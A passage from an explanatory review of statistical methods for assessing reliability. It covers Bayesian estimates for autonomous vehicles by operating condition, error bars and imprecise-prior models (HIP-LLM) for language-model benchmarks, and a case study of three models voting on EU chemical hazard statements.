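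Two crashes are weak evidence for a rate of exactly 20 per million miles. A classical 95% interval for snow and ice runs from about 2 to 72, so the overall rate in the new city could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 15. Even with this wide range, the company can see that it should test next on snow and ice, because another 10 million miles on dry roads would improve the pooled bound without measuring the crash rate on snow.

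### A separate estimate for each driving condition

Popov calls an assessment "black-box" if it uses only the total miles and total accidents. This requires assuming either that every mile carries the same risk or that the mix of miles will stay the same. He finds the first assumption implausible and the second hard to justify, especially early in a service's life. CBI as applied to road testing is also black-box.

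Popov's alternative starts from the operational design domain, the set of conditions for which a manufacturer claims its vehicle is safe. The assessor divides this domain into operating conditions, such as motorway driving in rain, and treats them as cells. Popov then applies the model he developed with Pietrantuono and Russo for web services. It uses a Dirichlet distribution for the shares of miles driven in each condition and a Beta distribution for the accident probability in each condition.

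He illustrates it with five invented conditions and a fleet of five cars that drive 500 miles in total without an accident. The prior profile is Dirichlet(10, 10, 40, 30, 10).

| Condition | Prior for accidents per mile | Prior mean | Miles driven | Posterior mean | Expected share of use, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beta(2, 299) | 0.0066 | 127 | 0.0047 | 10%, then 23% |
| 2 | Beta(2, 800) | 0.0025 | 123 | 0.0022 | 10%, then 22% |
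| 3 | Beta(2, 1500) | 0.0013 | 109 | 0.0012 | 40%, then 25% |
| 4 | Beta(2, 1000) | 0.0020 | 76 | 0.0019 | 30%, then 18% |
| 5 | Beta(1, 400) | 0.0025 | 65 | 0.0021 | 10%, then 13% |

The estimate for every condition improves, but the mean overall pfd rises from 0.0023 to 0.0025. The cars spent much more time than expected in condition 1, the most dangerous, so the overall estimate now gives that condition more weight. A black-box update would have made the assessor more confident after the same 500 miles.

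The rise is justified only if customers chose the routes. If the company sent the cars into condition 1 for testing, the assessor should keep the old profile, and the mean pfd would fall to 0.0020. In Popov's example, the miles count as ordinary operation.

Popov also uses the example to question whether CBI is conservative. The next table gives the probability that the overall pfd is below each of two limits. The row for three prior statements comes from applying the worst-case method to the probabilities his prior gives for pfds up to 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003.

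| Method | Pfd at most 0.002 | Pfd at most 0.003 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior, before the 500 miles | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| Black-box update of the full prior | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| CBI as Popov applies it | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| CBI with three prior statements | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| Multivariate update | 0.36 | 0.76 |

Popov's CBI figure of 0.93 is higher than the 0.91 from the full prior. CBI gives the worst result among all priors that satisfy its starting statements, so its figure cannot be higher than the result from any of those priors. Here the starting statements don't match the full prior, which gives 82% confidence in a pfd below 0.003 but only 3% in a pfd below 0.001. Popov's calculation uses the 82% for an engineering goal of 0.001.

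With the inputs corrected, CBI is more cautious than the black-box update, as it should be, but still more optimistic than the multivariate one. Popov's main objection therefore still holds. CBI protects the assessor against a badly chosen prior for the pfd, but not against a profile change that the model leaves out.

The multivariate model keeps the web-service model's doubtful assumption that the cells are independent. Popov acknowledges the problem but argues that a black-box model makes an even stronger assumption, equivalent to treating each mile as if the car had driven it in every condition at once. The correct assumption is probably somewhere between the two.

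Some manufacturers hope to avoid long road tests by checking a set of chosen scenarios. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) examines this approach. Popov objects that safety arguments based on scenarios usually ignore statistical confidence, so nobody can translate them into expected deaths. They also assume that a limited set of scenarios covers the risks on the road. The results would need to be weighted by how often each scenario occurs, which again requires the operational profile.

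### One fleet with many profiles

The average safety of a fleet may interest a manufacturer, but it may not reflect the risk to a passenger in a particular car. Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, proposes that each car estimate its usage profile from its own miles and take the accident probabilities for each condition from the whole fleet. This is possible because the model updates usage and accidents separately.

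In the five-car example, one car drove 7 of its 100 miles in condition 1 and another drove 45 there. These are their mean pfds after the accident-free miles:

| Car | From its own data only | From its own profile and fleet accident data |
|---|---|---|
| 7 miles in condition 1 | 0.0021 | 0.0019 |
| 45 miles in condition 1 | 0.0030 | 0.0026 |

The fleet's average pfd is 0.00245. If the manufacturer had promised a pfd below 0.0025, the fleet would meet that target on average, but the second car would not. The fleet data make the estimate for this car less pessimistic, because 127 accident-free miles in condition 1 are stronger evidence than the car's own 45. But the prior profile still has as much weight as the car's own 100 miles. If the car kept its recent mix of conditions, with 45% of its miles in condition 1, its mean pfd would be 0.0032.

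Popov suggests that manufacturers could use such estimates to warn or stop individual cars. Waymo recalled its entire robotaxi fleet after an accident in Phoenix. A targeted recall would suit a risk that comes from how some cars are used, but a software fault in every car may still require a full recall.

The examples use accident probabilities of a few per thousand miles, far higher than a real service could tolerate, so that 500 miles visibly change the results. At realistic rates, a car's own accident record would be almost uninformative for years, and nearly all the useful information about accidents would come from the fleet. The car's profile would still become clear within a few thousand miles.

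Popov looked for real data to test the method and found that accident databases in the United States, Britain and Germany lack the necessary detail. The method requires the miles driven in each condition as well as the accidents. Operators could collect both, since a car already has to identify its current conditions to check that it is still inside its design domain. A car that misclassified ice as rain would record the miles, and any crash, under the wrong condition.

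## Language models assessed from benchmarks

Most evidence about language models comes from benchmarks, whereas a self-driving car's record comes from public roads. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Its compilers decide how many questions of each kind to include, and that mix may be very different from the work people give the model.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues try to turn benchmark results into reliability estimates with a method called HIP-LLM, short for hierarchical imprecise probability, which they published in November 2025 and revised in January 2026. The assessor can enter an operational profile and prior knowledge, and the method predicts the chance that a language model will complete a given number of future tasks without failure. Newer models have replaced all four that they tested, so the scores here only illustrate the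 method. The scores are success rates, which equal one minus the probability of failure on demand (pfd).

### Error bars and the population behind a benchmark

At the AI company Anthropic, Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, had already proposed treating benchmark questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population. If a model gets a share s of n independent questions right, the standard error of its score is

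√(s(1 − s) / n),

and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way. HumanEval, a Python benchmark, has only 164 problems. A score of 84% there has a standard error of 2.9 percentage points, so the interval runs from 78% to 90%.

Many benchmarks include several questions about the same passage, and a model that misinterprets the passage may get them all wrong. Miller corrects for this with clustered standard errors, which account for the correlation between scores within a group. The next table shows the effect for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The last column divides the number of questions by the square of the ratio of clustered to unclustered standard errors, which gives the number of independent questions that would be equally informative.

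| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered error ÷ simple error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H (high-school reading comprehension) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

HIP-LLM's experiments include RACE-H and treat its questions as independent, which overstates the evidence from RACE-H by about a fifth. If the experiments had used DROP, the same assumption would have overstated the evidence from it ninefold.

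Asking the model each question several times reduces the variance of its average score less than asking new questions does. If each answer is scored right or wrong and the questions' difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, Miller shows that K answers per question multiply the variance by (1 + 2/K)/3. Even unlimited repetition leaves a third of the variance, which comes from the random choice of questions.

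The unseen population is an operational profile that nobody has written down. Miller illustrates his methods with two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 percentage points on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, and trails by 3.1 on HumanEval and 2.7 on MGSM. If the three kinds of task are equally common, Dreadnought is better by 1.1 points on average. If MATH-style problems make up more than about 54% of the work and the other two share the rest equally, Galleon is better. Error bars show how precisely each difference was measured, but the choice between the models also depends on the mix of tasks.

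### Bayesian versions of the same idea

HiBayES, which Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues published in 2025, replaces the error bars with a posterior distribution. It groups tasks into domains and subdomains and shares evidence between related subdomains (partial pooling). According to Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, HiBayES uses priors meant to express ignorance and, like Miller's method, assumes that the benchmark data represent actual use. Both methods estimate the chance of failing a single task but do not predict results over a run of future tasks.

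*Don't Pass@k* (2025) also takes a Bayesian approach, with a Dirichlet prior over the possible grades for each question. The prior can include earlier evidence if an assessor can justify it. The paper recommends declaring a difference between models only if their intervals do not overlap.

That rule can hide a real difference when both models answer the same questions. In Miller's invented MATH results, the models score 65.5% and 63.0%, each with a standard error of 0.7 points, so their 95% intervals overlap slightly. Miller instead analyses the difference on each question, which removes much of the variation in difficulty. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.2 to 3.8 points, which excludes zero.

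### A set of priors in place of one

HIP-LLM keeps the hierarchy of HiBayES but replaces its single prior with a set of priors (an imprecise prior). The assessor updates every prior in the set with the same data and reports the range of results, called the posterior envelope.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues introduce the idea with a coin that lands heads three times in ten tosses. With a Beta(2, 2) prior, the posterior is Beta(5, 9), and the mean probability of heads is 0.36. Suppose the assessor can't justify exactly 2 and 2 but is willing to say that both numbers lie between 1 and 3. The posterior mean is then

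(3 + α) / (10 + α + β), with α and β anywhere from 1 to 3.

It ranges from 4/14 (0.29), at α = 1 and β = 3, to 6/14 (0.43), at α = 3 and β = 1. The paper's narrower range, 0.31 to 0.38, is a mistake.

More tosses narrow the envelope. Its width after n tosses is 2/(n + 4), which is 0.14 after ten tosses and 0.002 after 1,000. The width doesn't depend on the number of heads. Under the Beta(2, 2) prior, ten heads in ten tosses are only about a third as likely as three heads, but both results give an envelope of the same width.

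An envelope is also only as conservative as the set of priors used to compute it. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) searches all priors that fit the assessor's statements, whereas the coin example considers only smooth Beta distributions within fixed limits. If an assessor uses the coin example's set for a model's pfd and the model completes 1,000 tasks without failure, the posterior mean pfd lies between 0.0010 and 0.0030. The standard ignorance prior Beta(½, ½) gives 0.0005, which falls outside the envelope because the set excludes that prior.

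### From subdomains to the whole model

HIP-LLM's domains are broad fields such as coding, and its subdomains are narrower kinds of task such as basic Python. If the model gets C of N tasks right in a subdomain, the method treats them as independent trials with an unknown success rate θ. All subdomains in a domain share one prior for θ,

Beta(μν, (1 − μ)ν),

where μ is its mean and ν its strength, measured in imaginary tasks. For given values of μ and ν, the posterior mean success rate in a subdomain is

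(C + μν) / (N + ν).

With μ = 0.8 and ν = 20, a subdomain with 5 successes in 10 tasks gets an estimate of 0.70, because the prior counts for twice as much as the data. With 500 successes in 1,000 tasks, the estimate is 0.51.

μ has a Beta(a, b) prior and ν has a Gamma prior, which covers all positive numbers and here has mean c/d, so the assessor doesn't have to know either value. Results from one subdomain change the assessor's beliefs about μ and ν, which changes the estimates for the other subdomains. If a model does badly in Python, the assessor also lowers the estimate for C++. The web-service model of Pietrantuono and colleagues could not do this, because it treated all cells as independent.

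HIP-LLM still treats whole domains as independent, on the grounds that coding and law, for example, draw on separate skills. An assessor who disagrees can make both subdomains of a larger domain.

Imprecision enters at the top of the hierarchy, where the assessor gives an interval for each of a, b, c and d. Each choice within those intervals leads to a different posterior. The operational profile then supplies weights for the subdomains and domains:

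overall success rate = Σ (domain weight × subdomain weight × θ).

The highest and lowest results across all choices form the envelope. To estimate the probability that n future tasks all succeed, the method averages the nth power of the overall success rate over each posterior.

The envelope has no simple formula, so Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues compute it from 160 sampled combinations of a, b, c and d per domain. Any error from sampling makes the envelope too narrow, because the sample may miss the combinations that give the most extreme results. If the sampling is uniform, there is a 77% chance that none of the 160 combinations has each of its four values in the top or bottom tenth of its interval. Searching for the extremes directly would be a safer basis for a cautious claim.

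This matters little for a model that fails often. The intervals in the experiments run from 1 to 12 for a and b and from 1 to 25 for c and d, so the average prior strength is at most 25 tasks. The smallest benchmark, MBPP, is a set of 257 basic Python problems, and RACE-H has 3,498 tasks.

### What happens when the mix of tasks changes

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5. For the coding domain, they used MBPP and DS-1000, which contains data-science problems. For the reasoning domain, they used RACE-H and BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about short passages.

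| Subdomain | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Sonnet 4.5 | Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 0.440 | 0.471 | 0.450 | 0.447 |
| DS-1000 | 0.490 | 0.420 | 0.493 | 0.483 |
| BoolQ | 0.890 | 0.909 | 0.900 | 0.883 |
| RACE-H | 0.820 | 0.552 | 0.840 | 0.859 |

They had no field data, so they set the weights in proportion to the sizes of the benchmarks. They then varied the share of reasoning tasks that resemble RACE-H. The next table shows the effect of the profile alone, with the scores taken as exact success rates.

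| Share of RACE-H tasks | GPT-4o, success rate | GPT-4o, chance of ten successes in a row | Sonnet 4.5, success rate | Sonnet 4.5, chance of ten successes in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.89 | 0.33 |
| 0.517 (benchmark sizes) | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.005 | 0.85 | 0.19 |

GPT-4o's success rate falls by 0.29, compared with 0.05 for Sonnet 4.5, because its two scores are much further apart, which matters under the profile-error identity. The simple standard error of GPT-4o's RACE-H score is only 0.008, so uncertainty about usage matters far more than uncertainty from testing. More benchmark questions in the same proportions would not help a buyer who doesn't know what the model will be asked to do.

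These scores need checking before anyone relies on them, even for the models tested. The paper's text ranks the models on RACE-H, from worst to best, as Haiku 3.5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5, but its table shows Haiku 3.5 as best and GPT-4o as worst by a wide margin. The paper also puts every model's chance of success on the next task at about 0.80 to 0.87, but GPT-4o's listed scores and the stated weights give only 0.68. Some of the figures probably come from a different set of results. The ranking of the models depends on which set is right, but the effect of the profile doesn't, since it follows from any gap between subdomains.

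The paper also suggests choosing between models according to how many tasks in a row must succeed. A hospital with a few critical questions might prefer a model whose probability of completing every task starts high but falls steeply as tasks are added. A legal team with many documents might prefer one whose probability starts lower but falls more slowly. If the success rates are known, this trade-off doesn't exist, because the model with the higher rate is more likely to complete any number of tasks. Strigini and Wright showed that uncertainty about the rates can make the two probability curves cross. After thousands of tests with many failures, though, the curves would cross only where both models are almost certain to fail at least once.

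### A comparison with a known answer

Nobody knows the true success rate of real models, so the January revision adds a simulation in which it is fixed at 0.5860. The simulated system has four subdomains, with 100, 500, 1,000 and 300 tasks in the small-sample version and ten times as many in the large-sample version.

The comparison covers four methods under three profiles. The first profile takes its weights from the sample sizes, as an assessor who ignores usage would. The second changes the true weights by up to 20%, and the third uses them unchanged. For HIP-LLM, the table gives the range of medians across its priors and the widest 90% interval.

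| Profile | Method | Small samples: median | Small samples: 90% interval | Large samples: median | Large samples: 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample sizes | Uniform priors | 0.5733 | 0.5549–0.5917 | 0.5907 | 0.5849–0.5965 |
| Sample sizes | Informative priors | 0.5749 | 0.5569–0.5924 | 0.5908 | 0.5849–0.5965 |
| Sample sizes | HiBayES | 0.5732 | 0.5552–0.5915 | 0.5909 | 0.5846–0.5969 |
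| Sample sizes | HIP-LLM | 0.5713–0.5751 | 0.5528–0.5937 | 0.5860–0.5866 | 0.5846–0.5968 |
| Approximate | Uniform priors | 0.5740 | 0.5460–0.6009 | 0.5887 | 0.5801–0.5973 |
| Approximate | Informative priors | 0.5756 | 0.5509–0.5995 | 0.5885 | 0.5799–0.5970 |
| Approximate | HiBayES | 0.5712 | 0.5438–0.5966 | 0.5887 | 0.5800–0.5980 |
| Approximate | HIP-LLM | 0.5698–0.5774 | 0.5421–0.6048 | 0.5752–0.5764 | 0.5794–0.5978 |
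| True | Uniform priors | 0.5782 | 0.5486–0.6062 | 0.5928 | 0.5836–0.6017 |
| True | Informative priors | 0.5796 | 0.5538–0.6042 | 0.5926 | 0.5837–0.6015 |
| True | HiBayES | 0.5750 | 0.5459–0.6011 | 0.5929 | 0.5838–0.6025 |
| True | HIP-LLM | 0.5738–0.5816 | 0.5446–0.6100 | 0.5784–0.5797 | 0.5832–0.6024 |

With small samples, the informative priors have the smallest error of the three methods that give a single median. But Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues centred those priors on the true success rates, which no real assessor would know. Even so, the error is only about 0.0015 lower than with uniform priors, and they acknowledge that this gain would disappear if the prior were wrong.

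Some medians in HIP-LLM's range are closer to the truth than the other methods' medians, and some are further from it. The assessor can't tell which end of the range is more accurate, so the range is useful as a warning about the prior but not as a more accurate estimate. HIP-LLM is also less precise with small samples and the true profile, where its 90% interval is about 14% wider than the one from uniform priors.

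The large-sample results for HIP-LLM contain an error. Under the approximate and true profiles, its medians lie entirely below its own 90% intervals, which is impossible because the widest interval must contain the median of every posterior in the set. The remaining large-sample row, where HIP-LLM appears almost exactly right, is also hard to trust, because its medians are about 0.004 below those of the other methods while its 90% interval is nearly the same as theirs.

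The simulation also does not show that a better profile gives a better estimate. With large samples, the other three methods are least accurate when they use the true profile. Chance can explain this, since the errors are well within the 90% intervals and the figures appear to come from one simulated data set of each size. The profile also happens to matter little for the four subdomains. With small samples, replacing the sample-size weights with the true ones moves the uniform-prior median by only 0.005. It would have been better to use GPT-4o's uneven scores and repeat the simulation many times.

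### Turning an opinion into intervals

The experiments with real models used wide intervals for a and b, which allow a prior mean anywhere from 0.08 to 0.92 and so express almost no prior opinion. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues show how an assessor could do better, using the example of an expert who believes that reliability in a domain is between 0.8 and 0.9. They translate this belief into a between 8 and 18 and b between 2 and 4.

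The mean of a Beta(a, b) distribution is a/(a + b), so a = 8 with b = 2 gives 0.8, and a = 18 with b = 2 gives 0.9. But the intervals also allow a = 8 with b = 4, which gives a mean of 0.67, a belief the expert never expressed. Two-fifths of the permitted combinations, measured by area, have a mean below 0.8.

If the assessor applies these priors directly to one subdomain, without the rest of the hierarchy, and the model completes 18 of 20 tasks, the posterior mean ranges from 0.81 to 0.90. If the set contained only priors with means between 0.8 and 0.9, it would range from 0.85 to 0.90. Nearly half the width of the first range therefore comes from the translation, not from the expert.

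The error is cautious here, but it would be optimistic if the expert had a low opinion of the model. The assessor can easily avoid it by asking for one interval for the mean and another for the strength, say 10 to 20 tasks, and calculating a and b from each pair of values.

An expert who says "between 0.8 and 0.9" may also mean that the success rate is nearly certain to lie in that range, but Beta(8, 2) and Beta(18, 2) each give it a probability of only about one third. The assessor should identify and correct such mismatches before any test results arrive. HIP-LLM can help by letting an expert try a prior on imagined results and see whether the conclusions look reasonable.

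### Obstacles to a prior from benchmark scores

An expert needs a reason to estimate 0.8 to 0.9, and the obvious one is a score on an earlier benchmark. How well that score supports the estimate depends on whether the model would do equally well on similar tasks in use.

**Prompt wording.** A benchmark usually words each question one way, while users word their requests in many ways. The wording is part of the demand, so success with one wording doesn't guarantee success with another. MGSM gives some idea of how much form can matter, because it contains the same mathematics problems in ten language versions. If translation never changed the outcome, the clustered standard error would be about 3.2 times the simple one. If outcomes were independent across versions, the two would be equal. Miller measured a ratio of 1.88, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28 between versions. Translation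 is a bigger change than rephrasing, so this correlation is not an estimate for reworded English prompts.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 three attempts at each MBPP task and counted a success if any attempt passed the tests. Its score rose only from 0.471 to 0.494, or six more tasks out of 257. (The main results list 0.450 for the same model, not 0.471.) If the attempts had been independent, each with a 0.471 chance of success, the score would have reached 0.85. The model therefore fails mostly on the same tasks each time. Some of these tasks may be too hard for it, but the prompts may also omit a detail that the tests check, in which case a small change of wording could raise the score considerably.

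Contamination occurs when benchmark questions and answers end up in a model's training data, which inflates its score. If a model has memorised 200 of 1,000 questions and gets 75% of the others right, it scores 80%. An assessor who uses this result as a prior, Beta(800, 200), will start with far too much confidence in a wrong figure. After 1,000 new tasks with a 75% success rate, the estimate will still be 0.775. A weaker prior with the same mean, Beta(8, 2), would give 0.750. An assessor who suspects contamination should therefore reduce the strength of the prior as well as its mean.

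**Noisy scoring.** HIP-LLM takes each recorded success or failure as correct. For open-ended work, the scorer is often another language model, which makes mistakes of its own. Suppose the judge rejects 2% of good answers and accepts 10% of bad ones. The recorded failure rate is then

0.02 + 0.88 × pfd.

Because the judge makes errors, a model with a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.001 appears to fail on 2.1% of tasks, about twenty times too often, while one with a pfd of 0.4 appears to fail on only 37%. Running more tests makes the recorded failure rate more precise but does not bring it closer to the pfd. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns against running statistics directly on raw judge scores and provides corrections for confidence intervals. Its framework is frequentist, although it concedes that one of the intervals it recommends is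 evidence in favour of Bayesian methods.

People can also disagree about what a failure is. A lawyer may reject an answer that leaves out an important consideration, while the same answer would be scored as correct on a benchmark because each statement is true. The prior and the test results have to use the same definition of failure, or the update combines two different quantities.

The main experiments cleared the model's context before every task. Many users continue one long conversation, where an early misunderstanding can cause errors in several later answers. To study this, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues ran 300 BoolQ questions in a single session. By the end, the model was receiving about 200 kilobytes of earlier conversation with each question.

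They then recalculated the envelopes with BoolQ success rates of 0.940 and 0.945 in place of 0.915 and found smooth, moderate shifts. With the stated weights, the larger change raises the overall success rate by only about 0.012. But the recalculation tests only the effect of a higher success rate, so it can't distinguish between two models that both succeed on 90% of tasks if one fails independently on each task and the other fails through entire sessions. With ten tasks per session, the first model completes about 35% of sessions without error and the second completes 90%.

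### Usage reports as operational profiles

Companies that run language models can see what people use them for. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point to *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 report from OpenAI, as the most comprehensive data on how different groups use that service. Anthropic's Clio system also gathers statistics on the tasks people give the company's models, while protecting users' privacy. The usage profile in HIP-LLM's experiments came from the sizes of the benchmarks, not from either of these sources.

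Such statistics could replace those weights, but the units have to match. HIP-LLM counts tasks, and one task may take many messages. Suppose half of all messages concern coding, and a coding task takes ten messages on average while every other task takes one. Coding then makes up only 9% of tasks. An assessor who used the share of messages as the weight would give coding more than five times the weight it should have.

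The benchmarks also have to cover the tasks people use the model for. People may use a model for personal advice or for drafting emails, which none of the four benchmarks covers. If such uses made up 40% of tasks and the model succeeded on 81% of the rest, its overall success rate could be anywhere from 49% to 89%. A larger usage report would not narrow this range. The assessor would need test results for the missing categories, or a justified prior for the model's success rates in them.

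A report based on millions of conversations would also make a Dirichlet distribution for the weights extremely narrow, which would mislead a hospital or a law firm whose work may be very different from the average. The assessor could instead give the published shares the weight of a few dozen tasks and update them with the organisation's own log. With a prior weight of 50 tasks and a published coding share of 15%, a firm whose first 200 tasks included 120 coding tasks would get an estimated coding share of 51%. For Sonnet 4.5, raising the coding share from 15% to 51% lowers the overall success rate from 0.81 to 0.67.

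An assessor who can't justify a particular prior weight can use a set of Dirichlet distributions, as Tunctürk and colleagues do. HIP-LLM allows uncertain weights in principle, but its published theorems and experiments treat each profile as fixed. Its envelopes therefore show only how much the conclusion depends on the prior for the success rates, and the assessor still has to vary the profile by hand.

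## Three language models voting on chemical hazard statements

The HIP-LLM experiments assessed one language model at a time, with hundreds or thousands of benchmark tasks in each subdomain. A November 2026 preprint by Tunctürk and colleagues applies the same method to three models that answer the same question and then vote. They had only nine different questions, so the prior matters far more than it did with the benchmarks.

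### The task and the tests

Chemical suppliers in the European Union describe dangers with standard phrases called hazard statements. Each has a code, such as H225 for "highly flammable liquid and vapour". According to the European Commission, manufacturers and importers classify most substances themselves, while the EU sets a harmonised classification for some. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) publishes both kinds of classification on its website.

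The system has three stages. One program finds a substance's ECHA page, another captures the page as images, and a language model reads the images and lists the hazard statement codes. Tunctürk and colleagues tested only the reading stage, using pages they saved in August 2026. Each demand is one substance, and an answer fails unless its codes match ECHA's record exactly.

The experiment tested GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model of the kind organisations run on their own computers. Each model read the pages for each of nine substances ten times, and three of the 270 calls failed because of server errors. The vote keeps every hazard code that at least two of the three models report.

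Two of the substances have a single hazard statement and seven have several. The researchers treated these groups as two subdomains and gave them operational weights of 0.20 and 0.80 without measuring usage. The weights could not be read directly from a usage log, because the number of hazard statements is part of the answer. An operator would need to sort incoming requests by a feature visible in advance, such as molecular size.

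The next table gives the test results and the posterior envelopes for the mean pfd. The last column counts each substance once, as a failure if the system failed on most of the runs for that substance.

| System | Failures, one statement | Failures, several statements | Envelope counted by run | Envelope counted by substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 70 | 0.0005–0.0361 | 0.0038–0.3351 |
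| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0 of 18 | 7 of 69 | 0.0822–0.1263 | 0.1187–0.4177 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0 of 20 | 30 of 70 | 0.3390–0.3769 | 0.3265–0.5636 |
| Vote, calculated from the three models | – | – | 0.0357–0.0620 | 0.0484–0.4066 |
| Vote, observed | 0 of 20 | 1 of 70 | 0.0120–0.0499 | 0.0039–0.3222 |

### Three perfect records with different bounds

None of the three models failed on any substance with a single hazard statement, yet the upper ends of the envelopes for that subdomain are 0.076 for GPT-5-mini, 0.115 for Gemini and 0.137 for Qwen. A separate uniform prior would have given all three a mean pfd of about 0.05.

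The differences come almost entirely from the other subdomain. In Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues' model, both subdomains share a mean success rate μ and a prior strength ν. After 20 successes in 20 runs, the posterior mean pfd for given values of μ and ν is

(1 − μ)ν / (20 + ν).

If ν is 10, this is 0.033 for μ = 0.9 and 0.13 for μ = 0.6. Qwen's 30 failures on the harder substances make low values of μ more plausible, which raises the model's bound on the easier ones.

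Some sharing of information between the subdomains is reasonable, since a model that misreads long lists may also misread short ones. But the shared prior treats the subdomains as interchangeable before testing, even though the researchers separated them because they expected one to be harder. Two subdomains also provide little evidence about how much subdomains vary, so the assessor's range for ν largely determines how strongly results in one affect the estimate for the other.

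The prior set allows higher bounds than the published ones. Tunctürk and colleagues kept the HIP-LLM experiments' intervals for a, b, c and d but sampled only 32 combinations. Another combination within those intervals, a = 1, b = 12, c = 25, d = 1, gives GPT-5-mini a pfd of about 0.11 on single-statement substances and about 0.06 overall, compared with the published upper ends of 0.076 and 0.036. The expected success rate under this prior is only 1/13, which few people would believe of GPT-5-mini. An assessor who rejects this prior should narrow the intervals for a and b instead of relying on its absence from the sample.

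### Ninety runs on nine substances

The envelopes counted by run treat all ten readings of a page as independent demands, but the failures were clustered by substance. Qwen failed all ten runs for three substances and none for the other six. All seven of Gemini's failures came from one substance. Repeated answers were to be expected because the researchers had set the randomness of both models' answers to its minimum.

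GPT-5-mini never failed, but counting by substance raises the upper end of its envelope from 0.036 to 0.335. Similarly, with a uniform prior for the whole system, ninety independent successes would give 95% confidence in a pfd below 0.032, while nine give the same confidence only in a pfd below 0.26.

The right answer may lie between these extremes, since repeated runs can differ. If the correlation between two runs on the same item is ρ, ten runs are worth

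10 / (1 + 9ρ)

independent ones. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured this correlation for seven models that judged whether answers agreed with a reference. On a balanced set of items, it lay between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgments were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. At those correlations, 90 runs on nine substances would be worth about 10 to 16 independent demands. The limit for endless repetition is 1/ρ per substance, so even a thousand runs on each would be worth at most 18.

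Tunctürk and colleagues acknowledge that their envelopes are probably too narrow and put the effective sample size between 9 and 267. The larger figure counts all three models' calls, but each model's estimate uses at most 90 of them.

Miller's clustered standard errors correct for repeated questions, but they need many groups. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that these standard errors are too small when there are few groups. Here the single-statement subdomain has two groups and no failures, so the data cannot show how much substances differ.

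Repeated runs still help find intermittent failures. Gemini failed on seven of its ten runs for one substance, so a single run would have had a 30% chance of missing the problem.

### When a vote beats its best member

Majority voting is an old technique for making computers tolerate faults. If three models each fail on 10% of demands independently, at least two fail together on 2.8%, so the vote improves on every member. For unequal models with failure probabilities a, b and c, the formula is

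ab + ac + bc − 2abc.

On substances with several statements, the lower ends of the envelopes are 0.0003 for GPT-5-mini, and 0.102 and 0.423 for Gemini and Qwen. The formula then gives the vote a failure probability of 0.043, nearly all of it from Gemini and Qwen failing together and outvoting GPT-5-mini. The vote is much better than Gemini or Qwen alone but worse than GPT-5-mini, whose envelope for these substances reaches only 0.026.

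The vote did better than this calculation predicted. If the models failed independently, Gemini and Qwen would both fail in about three runs, but this never happened. The researchers consider this weak evidence because the failures were concentrated in a few substances. If Gemini has one difficult substance and Qwen has three among the same seven, the chance of no overlap is 4/7.

The calculation also assumes that any two failures defeat the vote, but if one model omits H1 and another omits H2, each code can still get two votes. The only voted failure arose in a way the calculation leaves out. A server error removed Gemini from one run on acetone, so the other two models had to agree, and Qwen omitted a code. Because of this one run, counting a substance as failed if any of its runs failed changes the observed vote's envelope from 0.0039–0.3222 to 0.1157–0.4008.

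The program that combines the answers can fail too. If it fails with probability v and the models defeat the vote with probability Φ, the pfd is

v + (1 − v)Φ.

Adding models to the vote can reduce Φ but not v. Tunctürk and colleagues assumed v = 0.001 in the table. With v = 0.05, the vote's envelope becomes 0.083–0.108, and its lower end is no better than Gemini's.

The analysis also includes a shared cause that makes all three models fail at once. Even at its maximum, this raises the upper end only from 0.062 to 0.072, because the shared cause is defined as a fraction of the best model's failures, which are rare. A cause that affects only Gemini and Qwen could have a larger effect. If Qwen failed on every demand on which Gemini fails, the two would fail together on at least 10% of multi-statement substances instead of 4%.

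Other studies suggest that assessors should take shared errors seriously. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 0.843, below the best single model's 0.905, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Replacing Qwen with a stronger model would therefore reduce individual failures but might increase the proportion of failures that the models share.

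Tunctürk and colleagues conclude that voting protected against the weakest model but did not clearly outperform the best one. They advise designers to compare a vote with the best single model rather than with the average. A vote is more attractive to someone who must choose before knowing which model is best.

### The imprecise Dirichlet model

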